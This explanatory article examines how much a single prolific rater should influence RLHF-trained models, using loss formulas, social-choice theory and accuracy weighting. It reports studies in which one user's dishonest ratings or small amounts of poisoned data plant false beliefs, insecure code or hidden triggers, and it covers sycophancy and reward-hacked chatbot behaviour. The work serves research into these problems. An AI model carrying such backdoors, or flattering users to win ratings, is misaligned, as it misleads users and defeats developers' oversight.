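# How much repeated or high-volume feedback from one person should shift an AI model

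## How a person's ratings change a model

A large language model generates text by predicting which words are likely to follow a prompt. It acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, from a very large body of human writing, and at that stage it reproduces the patterns in that writing, including harmful ones. Developers then turn it into a usable assistant through post-training, much of which relies on human judgements. People compare answers, press a thumbs-up button or correct what the model wrote, and the developer trains the model to produce more of what they liked. The best-known technique for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention with ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022.

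Some chatbot users never press the rating buttons, while others press them every day for a year. What counts as a rating and what the training program does with it partly determine how much more say the frequent raters should have over the answers everyone else receives.

### Kinds of feedback

Early RLHF relied on paid raters. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers to the same prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Each ranking can be split into pairs, so four answers yield six comparisons and nine yield 36. Other developers show two answers and ask raters which they prefer and how strongly. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only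 which answer the rater preferred. Comparisons became the standard format largely because choosing the better of two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one.

Products also collect ratings from their users. A chatbot may have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or occasionally show two answers and ask which is better. Such ratings are easy to collect but sparse. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found that users of Meta's AI chatbot put a heart on roughly 0.1% of its messages. For training, they assembled a million examples, labelled each message 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't, and oversampled the hearts until they made up 10% of the set. People who never react still contribute, because every message they leave without a heart can enter the data as a 0. Oversampling also gives each heart about a hundred times more weight, relative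 to the messages without one, than it would have at its natural frequency.

Some feedback is behaviour that users don't intend as a rating. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried five signals from people chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger: whether the user continued the chat within ten minutes, love reactions, thumbs up, thumbs down, and written comments. Only continued chats and thumbs up were consistent enough to keep, and the team used them to select training examples. Comparisons by trained annotators remained the main signal because the user data was noisy even after heavy filtering.

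In coding and writing assistants, the natural feedback signal is the user's edit. A user who dislikes a suggestion may reject it or correct it, and the correction shows what they wanted. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) considers training the model directly on the corrected text and training it to reduce the amount of editing. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the code-editor company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into reward signals while the model is in live use. Two of the measures they report are whether the model's edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.

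Written complaints contain the most information per item but are the hardest feedback to turn into a number. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes one way to avoid that conversion, which is to train a model to produce the kind of answer that would have drawn a given comment, and then ask it for the kind that draws praise.

### From a comparison to a changed model

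Suppose a rater has seen answers A and B to the same prompt and picked A. Training needs a rule that connects such choices to some underlying quality, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assigns each answer a score r and sets the chance that a rater prefers A to

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A one-point lead makes it 73%, and a two-point lead makes it 88%. The chance depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

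Nobody observes the scores, so the developer trains a second model to estimate them. This reward model is typically a language model whose last layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number. For each comparison it scores both answers, and the training program computes the loss, a measure of how badly the scores predicted the rater's choice:

loss for one rating = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

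The program then adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss. One rating pushes on the gap between the two scores with a strength of 1 − σ(gap), so its effect depends on what the reward model already predicts. The strength is 0.12 when the rating confirms a two-point lead and 0.88 when it contradicts one. Hearts and thumbs come without a second answer to compare, so the reward model instead predicts the probability that a message will receive the reaction, and the loss measures the error in that probability.

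In the next step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer also keeps a frozen copy of the model from before this step and subtracts a penalty for drifting away from it:

objective = average reward − τ × (distance from the frozen copy).

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model can drift toward bad answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Even with it, developers need to choose the weight on users' ratings carefully. Han and colleagues combined a reward for predicted hearts with rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3). With the hearts weighted at 0.1, love reactions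 in a live test rose by 9.7%; at 0.3 they rose by 28%, with a larger loss in helpfulness. Pushing too hard on this reward also produced models that ended conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which earn hearts without helping users.

Direct methods leave out the reward model. The most widely used, direct preference optimization (DPO), relies on the mathematical result that the best possible model for the objective above implies the reward it maximizes. DPO can therefore calculate an answer's score from the language model itself, as β × log(new probability / old probability), where the old probability comes from the frozen copy and β corresponds to τ. (A further term depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared.) DPO puts these scores into the same Bradley-Terry loss and trains the language model on the comparisons in one stage. If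 training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, then with β at 0.1 the gap between their scores is about 0.14 and the predicted chance of the rater's choice is 53%. The loss is still large, so training continues to widen the gap.

### A sum over ratings

A reward model learns from many comparisons at once. With N ratings in the dataset, the training loss is their average:

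Loss = −(1/N) × Σₖ log σ(r(chosenₖ) − r(rejectedₖ)), for k = 1, 2, …, N.

The index k counts ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write each entry in the dataset as a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, with no field for the rater. They point out that the standard model assumes all raters share one preference mechanism, in which case identifying the rater would add nothing. In practice raters differ in expertise, attention and values, and Liu, Shi and Sun warn that ignoring these differences can bias the estimated reward.

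Putting the names back changes nothing in the arithmetic, since the same terms can be added up person by person. If person i gave nᵢ ratings, then

Loss = −(1/N) × Σᵢ (sum of the nᵢ terms from person i).

In this form, the formula has N terms, and each person contributes nᵢ of them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes anonymous pooling as standard, and under such pooling a person's weight rises in proportion to the number of ratings they give. DPO uses the same sum, and Lambert writes that it "treats every pair of preference data with equal weight".

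Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lists aggregation as a separate step in which developers combine judgements by majority rule or a similar method, but the step applies only where several annotators have judged the same output. Chatbot users mostly rate answers that nobody else has seen, so this step does not balance them against one another. The sum in the loss combines their ratings instead, whether or not anyone chose it for that purpose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general point that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a rule for collective decisions.

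Developers have long departed from the plain sum for other reasons. OpenAI found that pairs from the same ranking were so strongly correlated that its reward model overfitted when it trained on them as separate items. It therefore averaged all the pairs from a prompt into one training item, which stops a prompt with 36 pairs from outweighing one with six. It also accepted at most 200 prompts from any one customer account, though this cap applied to the customers who supplied the prompts, not to the contractors who did the judging. Nie and colleagues allowed no single AI character to supply more than 3% of the conversations in their curated data, however popular it was. Developers could apply the same averaging and caps to individual raters, provided they record who gave each rating.

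In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) use PRISM, a public dataset that links each judgement to the person who made it, and divide the loss from each rater by that rater's number of comparisons. Someone with 300 comparisons therefore initially has the same total weight as someone with three, a principle they call "one person, one voice". In their main scheme for keeping everybody's data, they then multiply each person's total by a second weight, which corrects for differences between the pool of raters and the population.

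### Where feedback lands

Feedback used in the training loss changes the model's shared weights, the numbers that produce its behaviour for every user. Feedback can also go into a personal memory or setting, where it changes only that person's answers. And it can reach the developer's staff, who read complaints and test results and then decide what to train, release or withdraw.

An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 involved all of these. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which affected the shared weights. OpenAI believes that this and other changes in the update weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. At the personal level, a user's stored memory made the flattery worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Staff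 decided to release the update because the small group of users in a live trial seemed to like it, even though some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off. Within days, after watching early use and reading users' reactions, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions and then restored the previous version.

Staff decisions about feedback follow no formula and leave little trace, yet they can change the shared default as much as training does. GitHub reports that it targets fixes at specific feedback from developers when it develops the model behind Copilot's edit suggestions. A single well-argued complaint might therefore change the product even if a thousand clicks from the same person go unread. Cursor's system, by contrast, turns users' responses into new shared weights largely automatically. Jackson and colleagues report that the company can release an updated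 model as often as every five hours, after checking it against a set of tests.

### Influence as a function of volume

If a person gives n ratings and everyone else's ratings stay the same, what function f(n) should describe that person's influence on what others get from the model?

In training, f(n) is the per-person weight, the total that all of one person's ratings carry in the loss. A developer can impose any such function by giving each of the person's ratings the weight f(n)/n:

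Loss = −(1/F) × Σᵢ f(nᵢ) × (average of the terms from person i), where F is the sum of all the f(nᵢ).

Let f(n) be the total weight given to one person's n ratings. Setting f(n) = n gives the ordinary sum over ratings. Setting f(n) = 1 for anyone who has rated at least once gives the rule of Sana and colleagues without their population weights. Many other functions fall between these two. With f(n) = √n, for instance, 400 ratings from one person would carry as much weight as single ratings from 20 people. The function f does not limit what the person's own copy of the assistant learns from those 400 ratings.

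A person's weight in the loss only roughly indicates their influence on the model's behaviour. Ratings that the reward model already predicts barely change it, so two people with equal weight can have very different effects. The person with more unusual tastes will usually have the larger effect. User ratings as a whole also compete with other rewards, as the hearts did with helpfulness and safety at Meta, and the penalty for drift limits how far all of these rewards can change the model. To measure the actual effect of a person's ratings, a developer has to train the model with and without them and compare the results.

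A developer also has to decide what n counts. A contractor who ranks nine answers has made one judgement if the developer counts rankings, or 36 if the developer counts pairs. Sana and colleagues likewise extract many comparisons from a single turn of conversation in which a person scored several answers. The choice of unit doesn't affect a person's total if f(n) = 1, but if f grows with n, counting pairs gives more weight to people who happened to be shown more answers.

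## What happens when every rating counts the same

Suppose 1,000 people rate a product's answers over a year. Of these, 999 give two ratings each and one gives 2,000, for a total of 3,998. The heavy rater supplies 50.03% of the ratings and each of the others 0.05%. Under pooled training, these percentages are also their shares of the loss. Weighting people equally would give each person 0.1%.

The imbalance does little harm when the heavy rater wants what everyone else wants. Suppose instead that the heavy rater likes short answers and the other 999 raters like thorough ones. Half of the loss now favors short answers, but the developer can't tell from that share alone how often the model will give them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a result that connects that share to the frequency, under certain assumptions.

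### A rater drawn at random

Their analysis describes every answer by a fixed list of numerical features, which could include length or formality. A person's liking for an answer is a weighted sum of these features, and people differ only in their weights. Such preferences are called linear. A query is a prompt with two possible answers, and d is the first answer's features minus the second's. If θᵢ is person i's list of weights, θᵢ · d measures how much more person i likes the first answer, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns that number into the chance that i picks it. Pooled training fits a single list of weights, θ, to everybody's ratings.

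Training has converged when no small change to θ reduces the loss any further. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives

average over queries of [m − σ(θ · d)] × d = 0,

where m is the share of the ratings on a query that favour the first answer, and σ(θ · d) is the model's own chance of choosing it. The model's choices therefore match the ratings on average for every feature. If the ratings lean toward longer answers by some amount, the model's choices lean that way by the same amount.

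What person i gains from the released model, compared with tossing a coin between the two answers, is

average over queries of [model's chance of choosing the first − ½] × (θᵢ · d).

This gain depends on the model's choices only through the averages that training has already matched to the ratings, so replacing the model's chance with m doesn't change it. It follows that pooled training gives every person the same expected benefit as answering each query by picking one of its raters at random, in proportion to how many ratings each supplied, and following that rater's choice (Proposition 4).

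In the running example, if everyone spreads their ratings over the same mix of queries, the draw picks the heavy rater half the time. On queries where the heavy rater always prefers a short answer and the other 999 never do, half of the answers are short. If each person had equal weight, one in a thousand would be.

The proposition requires queries to have the same distribution in the training data as after release, and the features to stay fixed, as they do when a developer trains only a final layer on top of a frozen model. Training a whole language model also changes its internal features, so the result becomes approximate, and Wojtowicz and colleagues leave the size of the error to future work. Even when the result is exact, it applies to average benefits, so the model may favour the heavy rater more on some queries and less on others.

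The proposition also assumes that the released model chooses between answers with exactly the probabilities that the fit gives, but reinforcement learning can make those probabilities more extreme. Under the objective with the drift penalty τ, the best possible model multiplies the frozen copy's odds by e^(score gap / τ). With 2,000 ratings on one side and 1,998 on the other, the score gap is about 0.001, and at τ = 0.1 the odds hardly move. If the heavy rater gives 4,000 ratings, the random draw picks them 67% of the time and the score gap is 0.69. Dividing by τ gives 6.9, so if the frozen copy was evenly split, the new model would give the heavy rater's answer about 1,000 times as often as the other. DPO has the same optimum. Developers usually stop training before reaching it, but the answer favored by a modest majority of the ratings can still make up a far larger share of the model's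 answers than of the ratings.

### Honesty, exaggeration and volume

Raters who know their ratings shape the model may be tempted to misreport their preferences. Corollary 1 covers raters who always pick the answer they prefer, however slight the preference. With such raters, pooled training amounts to a weighted vote on each query. If each person's weight is the same on every query, this vote is a random dictatorship, a voting rule that picks one voter at random and adopts that voter's choice. The rule is strategyproof, since raters who pick the answer they like less only make the model more likely to give it.

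The proof treats the weights as fixed before anyone reports, but chatbot users set their own weights by choosing how often to rate. Strategyproofness in the sense of Corollary 1 therefore doesn't prevent someone from gaining influence by rating more. The heavy rater gains nothing by lying about any single pair of answers but gains a great deal by rating more pairs. Their weight would be 0.1% with two ratings, is 50% with 2,000, and would be 67% with 4,000.

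Real raters do waver. If each person's ratings follow the Bradley-Terry formula and weights are again the same on every query, Corollary 3 shows that anyone with a positive weight does better by exaggerating their preferences, and that exaggerating more always helps further. Say the heavy rater mildly prefers short answers and would honestly pick them 60% of the time, while the others would pick them 40% of the time. Honest ratings lead to short answers half the time. If the heavy rater always picks the short answer, the figure rises to 70%. If one of the other 999 exaggerated in the opposite direction, the figure would move by 0.02 percentage points. The departure from a random dictatorship shrinks exponentially as raters become more decisive, so exaggeration matters most when their preferences are weak.

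Equal weights wouldn't satisfy everyone either. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators from their choices between chatbot answers, and found that pooled training would leave some of them worse off than a coin toss. So would a random dictatorship with equal weights, which follows the preferences of one annotator picked at random. But a developer who knows who gave each rating can steer the same training method to any weighted average of people's preferences by reweighting their ratings query by query.

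### One user's ratings in a real model

Language models don't have linear preferences over a short list of features, so we need experiments to find out how one person's ratings affect them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a single user with no special access, who could only write prompts and rate the model's answers thumbs up or thumbs down. They mixed this user's dishonest ratings with ordinary ones from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and trained Zephyr-7B-beta on the mixture. Zephyr is an open model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings instead of comparisons.

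In the basic test, 200 of the dataset's 2,000 ratings were dishonest. The model chose a false statement about a made-up animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training, and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Other attacks used the same proportions. One made the model favour an insecure way of writing code, which then appeared in 60% of its solutions to open-ended programming tasks. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the attack.

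The team then used false financial news to test different combinations of up to 1,000 dishonest ratings and up to 10,000 ordinary ones. With no dishonest ratings, the model picked the false headline 34% of the time, since small models often guess wrongly about such things. A hundred dishonest ratings were enough to raise that rate by a statistically significant amount. With 10,000 ordinary ratings added to those hundred, the model still picked the false headline 73% of the time.

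Those 100 ratings made up only 1% of the data. The random-labeler result, in which a rater is drawn separately for each query, suggests how they could still have such a large effect. Few of the ordinary ratings concerned stock-market headlines, so the simulated user supplied nearly all the feedback on that subject. Hillel and colleagues similarly hypothesize that, during training, the dishonest ratings all push the model in one direction, while ordinary ratings mostly push it in unrelated directions and so cancel little of the effect.

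Most of these figures come from questions with two options, and the effects were much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With datasets of up to 5,000 ratings, up to 40% of them dishonest, the model reverted to its original answers about both the made-up animal and the financial news. At 10,000 ratings, half of them dishonest, false content appeared in 16% of its answers. Insecure code was easier to induce, perhaps because the model could already write it and only had to become more likely to do so.

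The 2026 version of *LLM Hypnosis*, a workshop poster at the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports that the effects persist under DPO as well as KTO. With DPO, Hillel and colleagues measured an effect of about 11% on the multiple-choice test and 5% in open answers. They call this comparable to KTO, but the multiple-choice effect is well below the 51% and 65% they found on the same test.

The experiments used only models of about 7 billion parameters, with a fixed dataset in place of other users. Nobody in that dataset had a reason to rate the false claims down, whereas some real users would. Commercial developers may also filter ratings in ways outsiders can't test. The experiments show that one person's ratings can change a model's answers on a subject nobody else rates, but not how many ratings a large commercial model would require.

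### Why random errors do less damage

A few hundred ratings can have these effects, yet reward models tolerate tens of thousands of wrong labels. The evidence comes from *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), a study of choice blindness, people's tendency not to notice when the option they chose is swapped for another. Fifty participants compared AI answers and then had to justify some of their choices. In 200 cases, Wu presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked, and participants missed 91% of the swaps. Some of the ratings in any dataset may therefore reflect very little about what raters prefer.

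To test the effect of wrong labels, Wu trained reward models on a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of them. Wu then measured the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the better and worse answers in a separate test set. The margin halved when 16.3% of the labels (about 26,000) were wrong in a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% (about 52,000) were wrong in a model with 2 billion.

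Arithmetic gives a similar figure. If a share ½ + a of the ratings favours the better answer and a random share s of the labels is swapped, the majority falls to ½ + a(1 − 2s). The lead over ½ halves at s = 25%, which is between Wu's two measurements. In the running example, a heavy rater who pressed buttons at random would get about 1,000 of their 2,000 ratings wrong, or 25% of the dataset. One careless person could therefore remove about half of the model's training signal without trying to influence the model.

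The usual quality check wouldn't reveal much of this. With 10% of the labels wrong, the smaller model's accuracy at picking the better of two answers fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to the same prompt. With 50% of the labels wrong, the chosen answers were no better than random picks, even though the reward model's scores for them kept rising as the number of answers increased.

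It also matters which labels are wrong. Wu swapped 30% of the labels, first in the pairs with the clearest winners and then in the closest calls. In the smaller model, errors in the clear pairs reversed 23% of the reward model's preferences. Errors in the close calls reversed 40%, nearly as many as when half of all labels were wrong at random. Differences in taste are probably most common in close calls, so labels from a heavy rater with unusual tastes may do more damage than the same number of random errors.

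The gap between Wu's tens of thousands of labels and Hillel's hundred has two main causes. Random errors are spread across every subject, and correct ratings outnumber them on most subjects. If 100 of 10,100 labels are wrong at random, the correct majority loses about 2% of its lead. If those 100 labels all concern one subject that nobody else rates, no correct ratings offset them.

The two studies also measured different things. Wu's margin is an average over thousands of pairs on many subjects, so only widespread damage would move it. Hillel and colleagues tested the specific claims the simulated user was promoting. Their altered models might well have passed a test like Wu's, just as they kept their general knowledge scores.

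Other attacks on preference data have also needed only a small share of it. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on reward models, summarizes work from 2024 in which attackers planted a hidden behaviour through DPO with 0.5% of the data, or manipulated models by reversing a carefully selected 0.3% of the labels.

### Number or share

Having ten times as many users would cut the heavy rater's influence by a factor of ten if that influence depends on their share of the data, but not if it depends on their number of ratings. Experiments have given conflicting results on which it is.

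In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 21 models and found that the share of altered data mattered a great deal. They changed 3% of a preference dataset so that the preferred answers mentioned a target such as Tesla or Starbucks whenever the prompt contained a certain phrase, and then trained each model with DPO. Averaged over four targets, mentions rose by less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most susceptible. Susceptibility rose with size in one family of models and fell in another, so larger models weren't consistently safer.

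When Fu and colleagues varied the altered share r from 0.01% to 5%, the logarithm of the target's frequency rose roughly in a straight line. For the model Llama-3-8B and the target Tesla, the fitted line is

log(frequency) = 143.37 r − 7.41.

Each additional percentage point of altered data makes the model mention Tesla about four times as often. By this formula, it does so in 0.25% of answers when 1% of the data is altered, in 4.5% at 3% and in 79% at 5%. For this target, altering less than 1% of the data has almost no effect, although Fu and colleagues conclude that even a little poisoned data can change a model dramatically. Above 1%, the effect grows much faster than the share, so doubling the number of ratings someone gives could far more than double their influence. The dataset's size stayed the same, so the number of altered examples rose with their share, and the experiment can't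 separate the effects of the two.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the number of poisoned documents from their share of the pre-training text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed in documents in which gibberish followed a rare trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, and with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, but having more than twenty times as much clean text made no clear difference to the attack.

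The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train an already trained model on example answers. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the requests contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Further training on only clean data gradually weakened a similar trigger planted in pre-training.

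These findings carry over to ratings only in part. A trigger phrase appears nowhere in the clean data, so no amount of clean data contradicts what the model learns about it. But when a heavy rater favors shorter answers everywhere, ratings from people who like thorough answers counteract that preference. The attackers in these experiments also wrote the text that the model learned to imitate, whereas a user who rates answers can only reinforce what the model has produced. Souly and colleagues did not test ratings, or whether the pre-training attacks survive post-training. The closest evidence for ratings is the fake-news experiment with Zephyr, which shows the same pattern on an uncontested subject, but with at most 10,000 ordinary ratings.

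Whether clean data dilutes the effect may depend more on its subject than on its amount. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned small models on poisoned examples involving bird names, which could make a model adopt a persona. Adding clean examples to a fixed set of 600 poisoned ones sometimes strengthened the effect. When the clean examples were general instructions instead, the persona almost never appeared. With Zephyr, by contrast, general ratings diluted the false news very little. Developers therefore can't count on a large volume of ordinary feedback to outweigh one person's, though it sometimes does.

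The most useful figure for ratings is probably a person's share of the ratings on a particular subject. The table shows the heavy rater's share when all 2,000 of their ratings are on one subject, first with the running example's 999 other raters and then with 999,999. The other raters still give two ratings each.

| Subject of the heavy rater's 2,000 ratings | Share with 999 others | Share with 999,999 others |
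|---|---|---|
| Draws all of the others' ratings | 50% | 0.1% |
| Draws 10% of the others' ratings | 91% | 1% |
| Draws 0.1% of the others' ratings | 99.9% | 50% |
| Draws none of the others' ratings | 100% | 100% |

A thousandfold increase in users protects popular subjects but not the most obscure ones. Even a subject that comes up often can draw few ratings. Han and colleagues found that users at Meta gave roughly one heart for every 1,000 messages. At that rate, a subject would have to come up in two million messages before other users' hearts matched this one person's 2,000 ratings.

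## Deciding what a person's ratings stand for

Whether someone who gives 2,000 ratings should have more say than someone who gives two depends on why the developer wants ratings. Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters' judgements can play: extension, evidence and authority. In the extension role, raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers don't have time to review. In the evidence role, their judgements help the developer find something out, such as whether an answer is true or whether most people would find it offensive. In the authority role, the developer has a reason to follow the raters' choice because of who they are, even if it thinks that choice is wrong.

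Coyne finds examples of extension, evidence and authority in published work. The example of extension is InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and, when hiring contractors, tended to turn down those who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A team at Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and hoped for the wisdom of the crowd, which Coyne classes as evidence. The example of authority is jury learning, in which the developer chooses which groups of people should determine the outcome, and in what proportions.

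Chatbot users who press a thumbs-down button get no instructions. One may be reporting an error, another expressing a dislike, and another objecting to the chatbot discussing the subject. Coyne warns that unclear instructions fill the training data with a "fragmented hodgepodge" of such judgements, and recommends a separate training process for each quality the developer cares about.

### What each role implies for volume

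Coyne doesn't discuss how much influence a person should gain by rating more often, so the following points about volume are inferences from the three definitions.

Under extension, the designers delegate rating, and more ratings are useful as long as they cover new cases. A contractor who judges 2,000 different prompts as the designers would have saves them 2,000 decisions, while judging the same prompt 2,000 times saves only one. The contractor gains no say over the model, because the designers can overrule any rating they disagree with. Relying on one prolific contractor carries a risk, since a single misreading of the guidelines can affect all 2,000 judgements, but the designers can catch it by judging a sample themselves.

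When ratings are evidence about a fact, each one counts only if it brings new information. Suppose an answer is as likely to be right as wrong, and a user who checks such answers reaches the correct verdict 80% of the time. One thumbs-down from this user makes the odds 4 to 1 that the answer is wrong. If another user, equally accurate, checks it independently and agrees, the odds rise to 16 to 1. If the first user presses the button again instead, the odds stay at 4 to 1. The first user can add new information by consulting another source or by finding the error in a different answer.

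Ratings can also be evidence about what people want, like answers to a poll. Polling one person 2,000 times would measure that person's preferences very precisely, but no one else's. A few dozen ratings would probably establish that the heavy rater in the running example likes short answers, and the remaining ratings provide almost no evidence about the other 999 people. Coyne allows that some people may be unusually good at detecting what their community thinks. Their reports might deserve extra weight, but people aren't asked to report on others' views when they click a thumbs-down button.

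If ratings are an exercise of authority, their volume is irrelevant, just as a legislator gets no extra votes for making more speeches. But weighting people equally isn't enough to give them authority. Coyne argues that a lone annotator has none, and that a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer consents to their having it. People who choose to rate are not a random selection and may not be representative. Counting each of them once removes the heavy rater's advantage but still gives no say to people who never rate. Population weights like those of Sana and colleagues help only with traits the developer has measured.

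Coyne also warns about developers who largely make decisions themselves but credit them to others, and so appear to shed responsibility for any harm. A developer that justified an update by saying users had voted for it would invite this criticism, especially if a few people had cast most of the votes.

### Arguments for letting volume count

Someone who works with a coding assistant eight hours a day has more to lose from a bad update than someone who opens it once a month. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, make the general point that an AI system affects some people more than others, so they may deserve different consideration. But how many ratings people give also depends on their free time. A nurse who checks a drug interaction between seeing patients may depend on the answer far more than a hobbyist who chats all evening, yet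 the hobbyist has more time to rate. Job applicants screened by a model have a lot at stake and may never see a rating button. If stakes justify extra weight, the developer can assign it directly to the affected groups. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a deliberative council could set such weights with expert advice.

Frequent users may also know the system better because they have seen its recurring mistakes, and they may be quicker to notice when a fluent answer is wrong. This is a good reason to give weight to knowledge, but a high number of ratings can have other causes. A contractor paid by the item has a reason to rate quickly, and a script can rate thousands of answers without understanding any of them. Familiarity with a chatbot also doesn't make someone a good judge of its medical advice.

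A third argument is based on strength of feeling. Giving each person one vote counts mild and desperate preferences equally, and Bachmann and colleagues would ideally have a system consider intensity when it balances people's interests over many decisions. Clicks are a poor measure of intensity because they take almost no effort. Someone who marks down 300 answers after a dispute over a refund feels strongly about the refund, not the answers. Developers could use raters' own reports of how strong their preferences are, which they usually discard, but raters would then have a reason to exaggerate.

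Finally, heavy raters do more of the work. Bachmann and colleagues cite research that found that people whose data helps to build AI systems typically lack recognition, compensation and meaningful influence. Fairness may well require developers to offer them something. But pay and credit would come from the developer, whereas giving their ratings extra weight in the shared default would reduce other users' influence. Contractors already receive pay for their ratings. According to this research, contributors lack influence over the system's design and the terms on which they take part, and a developer could grant that without counting their ratings more heavily.

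Heavy users may still be better informed or more affected on average. A developer could test their accuracy, ask what they use the product for, and weight ratings by the results instead of by the number of clicks.

### Anonymity and the case for breaking it

Voting theory has a formal condition for treating people alike, called anonymity. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, define it to mean that the result stays the same if two voters swap their ballots. This rules out dictatorship and any other scheme in which some people's votes count for more than others'.

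Pooled training discards the raters' names, but that doesn't make it anonymous in this sense. Let the heavy rater swap tastes with one of the other 999 people while both keep rating as often as before. One person still wants short answers and 999 still want thorough ones, yet the share of ratings that favour short answers falls from 50.03% to 0.05%. Equal per-person weights prevent this. (If a ballot means a person's entire batch of ratings, the 2,000 ratings change hands in the swap and pooled training passes the test. The condition therefore has no force against volume until the developer decides that a ballot is an opinion and not a batch.)

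Conitzer and colleagues doubt that AI developers should always respect anonymity, because some raters have more experience or a better reputation than others, and some aren't fully independent of other raters. Bachmann and colleagues add that a system can satisfy anonymity by ignoring everybody equally. These are reasons to weight people unequally, but not to give someone more weight for submitting more ratings. Influence between raters is a reason to count some ratings less.

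### Weighting people by their accuracy

For questions with a correct answer, there is a formula for the best unequal weights. Nitzan and Paroush derived it in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) for people who have identical objectives but differ in their ability to find the right course of action. A person who is right with probability p gets the weight

w = log(p / (1 − p)),

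and the answer with the larger total weight wins. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give the conditions under which no other rule is more likely to find the correct answer. Each person's accuracy must be known, their errors must be independent, and the two answers must be equally likely beforehand. Each vote then multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by p / (1 − p), and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

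Suppose Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Carl 60% each. With natural logarithms, Ana's weight is 2.20 and the others' are 0.41 each, so Ana's verdict stands even when both others disagree with her. The weighted vote is therefore right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple majority vote. When abilities are closer, two people can outweigh the best one. If Ana were right 80% of the time and Ben and Carl 70% each, their combined weight of 1.69 would exceed her 1.39.

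The formula does not include the number of ratings. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025), a paper on voting in online organizations, points out that a voter's weight depends only on their competence, and that someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero.

A heavy rater who pressed buttons at random should therefore have no influence, whether they gave 2,000 ratings or two million. Counting every rating equally can also make the group less accurate. If Ben entered his verdict seven times and the developer treated the entries as independent votes, their combined weight would be 2.84, more than the 2.60 that Ana and Carl have together. Ben would decide every question, and accuracy would fall from 90% to 60%.

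Volume does help the developer estimate p, the person's accuracy. If a person has answered m questions with known answers and got k right, Berend and Kontorovich estimate p as k/m. Eight out of ten and 800 out of 1,000 both give 80%, but the standard error is about 13 percentage points for the short record and 1.3 for the long one. The formula fails on very short records, since one correct answer out of one implies perfect accuracy and an infinite weight.

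A Bayesian version avoids this by starting from an assumption about how accurate people are and updating it with each checked answer. If every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start, the weight becomes log((k + 1) / (m − k + 1)). That is 0.69 after one correct answer out of one, 1.10 after eight out of ten and 1.38 after 800 out of 1,000. At 80% accuracy, a longer record gets more weight because it is less likely to be due to luck, but the weight levels off at 1.39. Only ratings that the developer has checked against the truth count towards m. A preference, such as liking short answers, has no truth to check against, so p has no meaning for it.

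### Filtering raters and learning whom to trust

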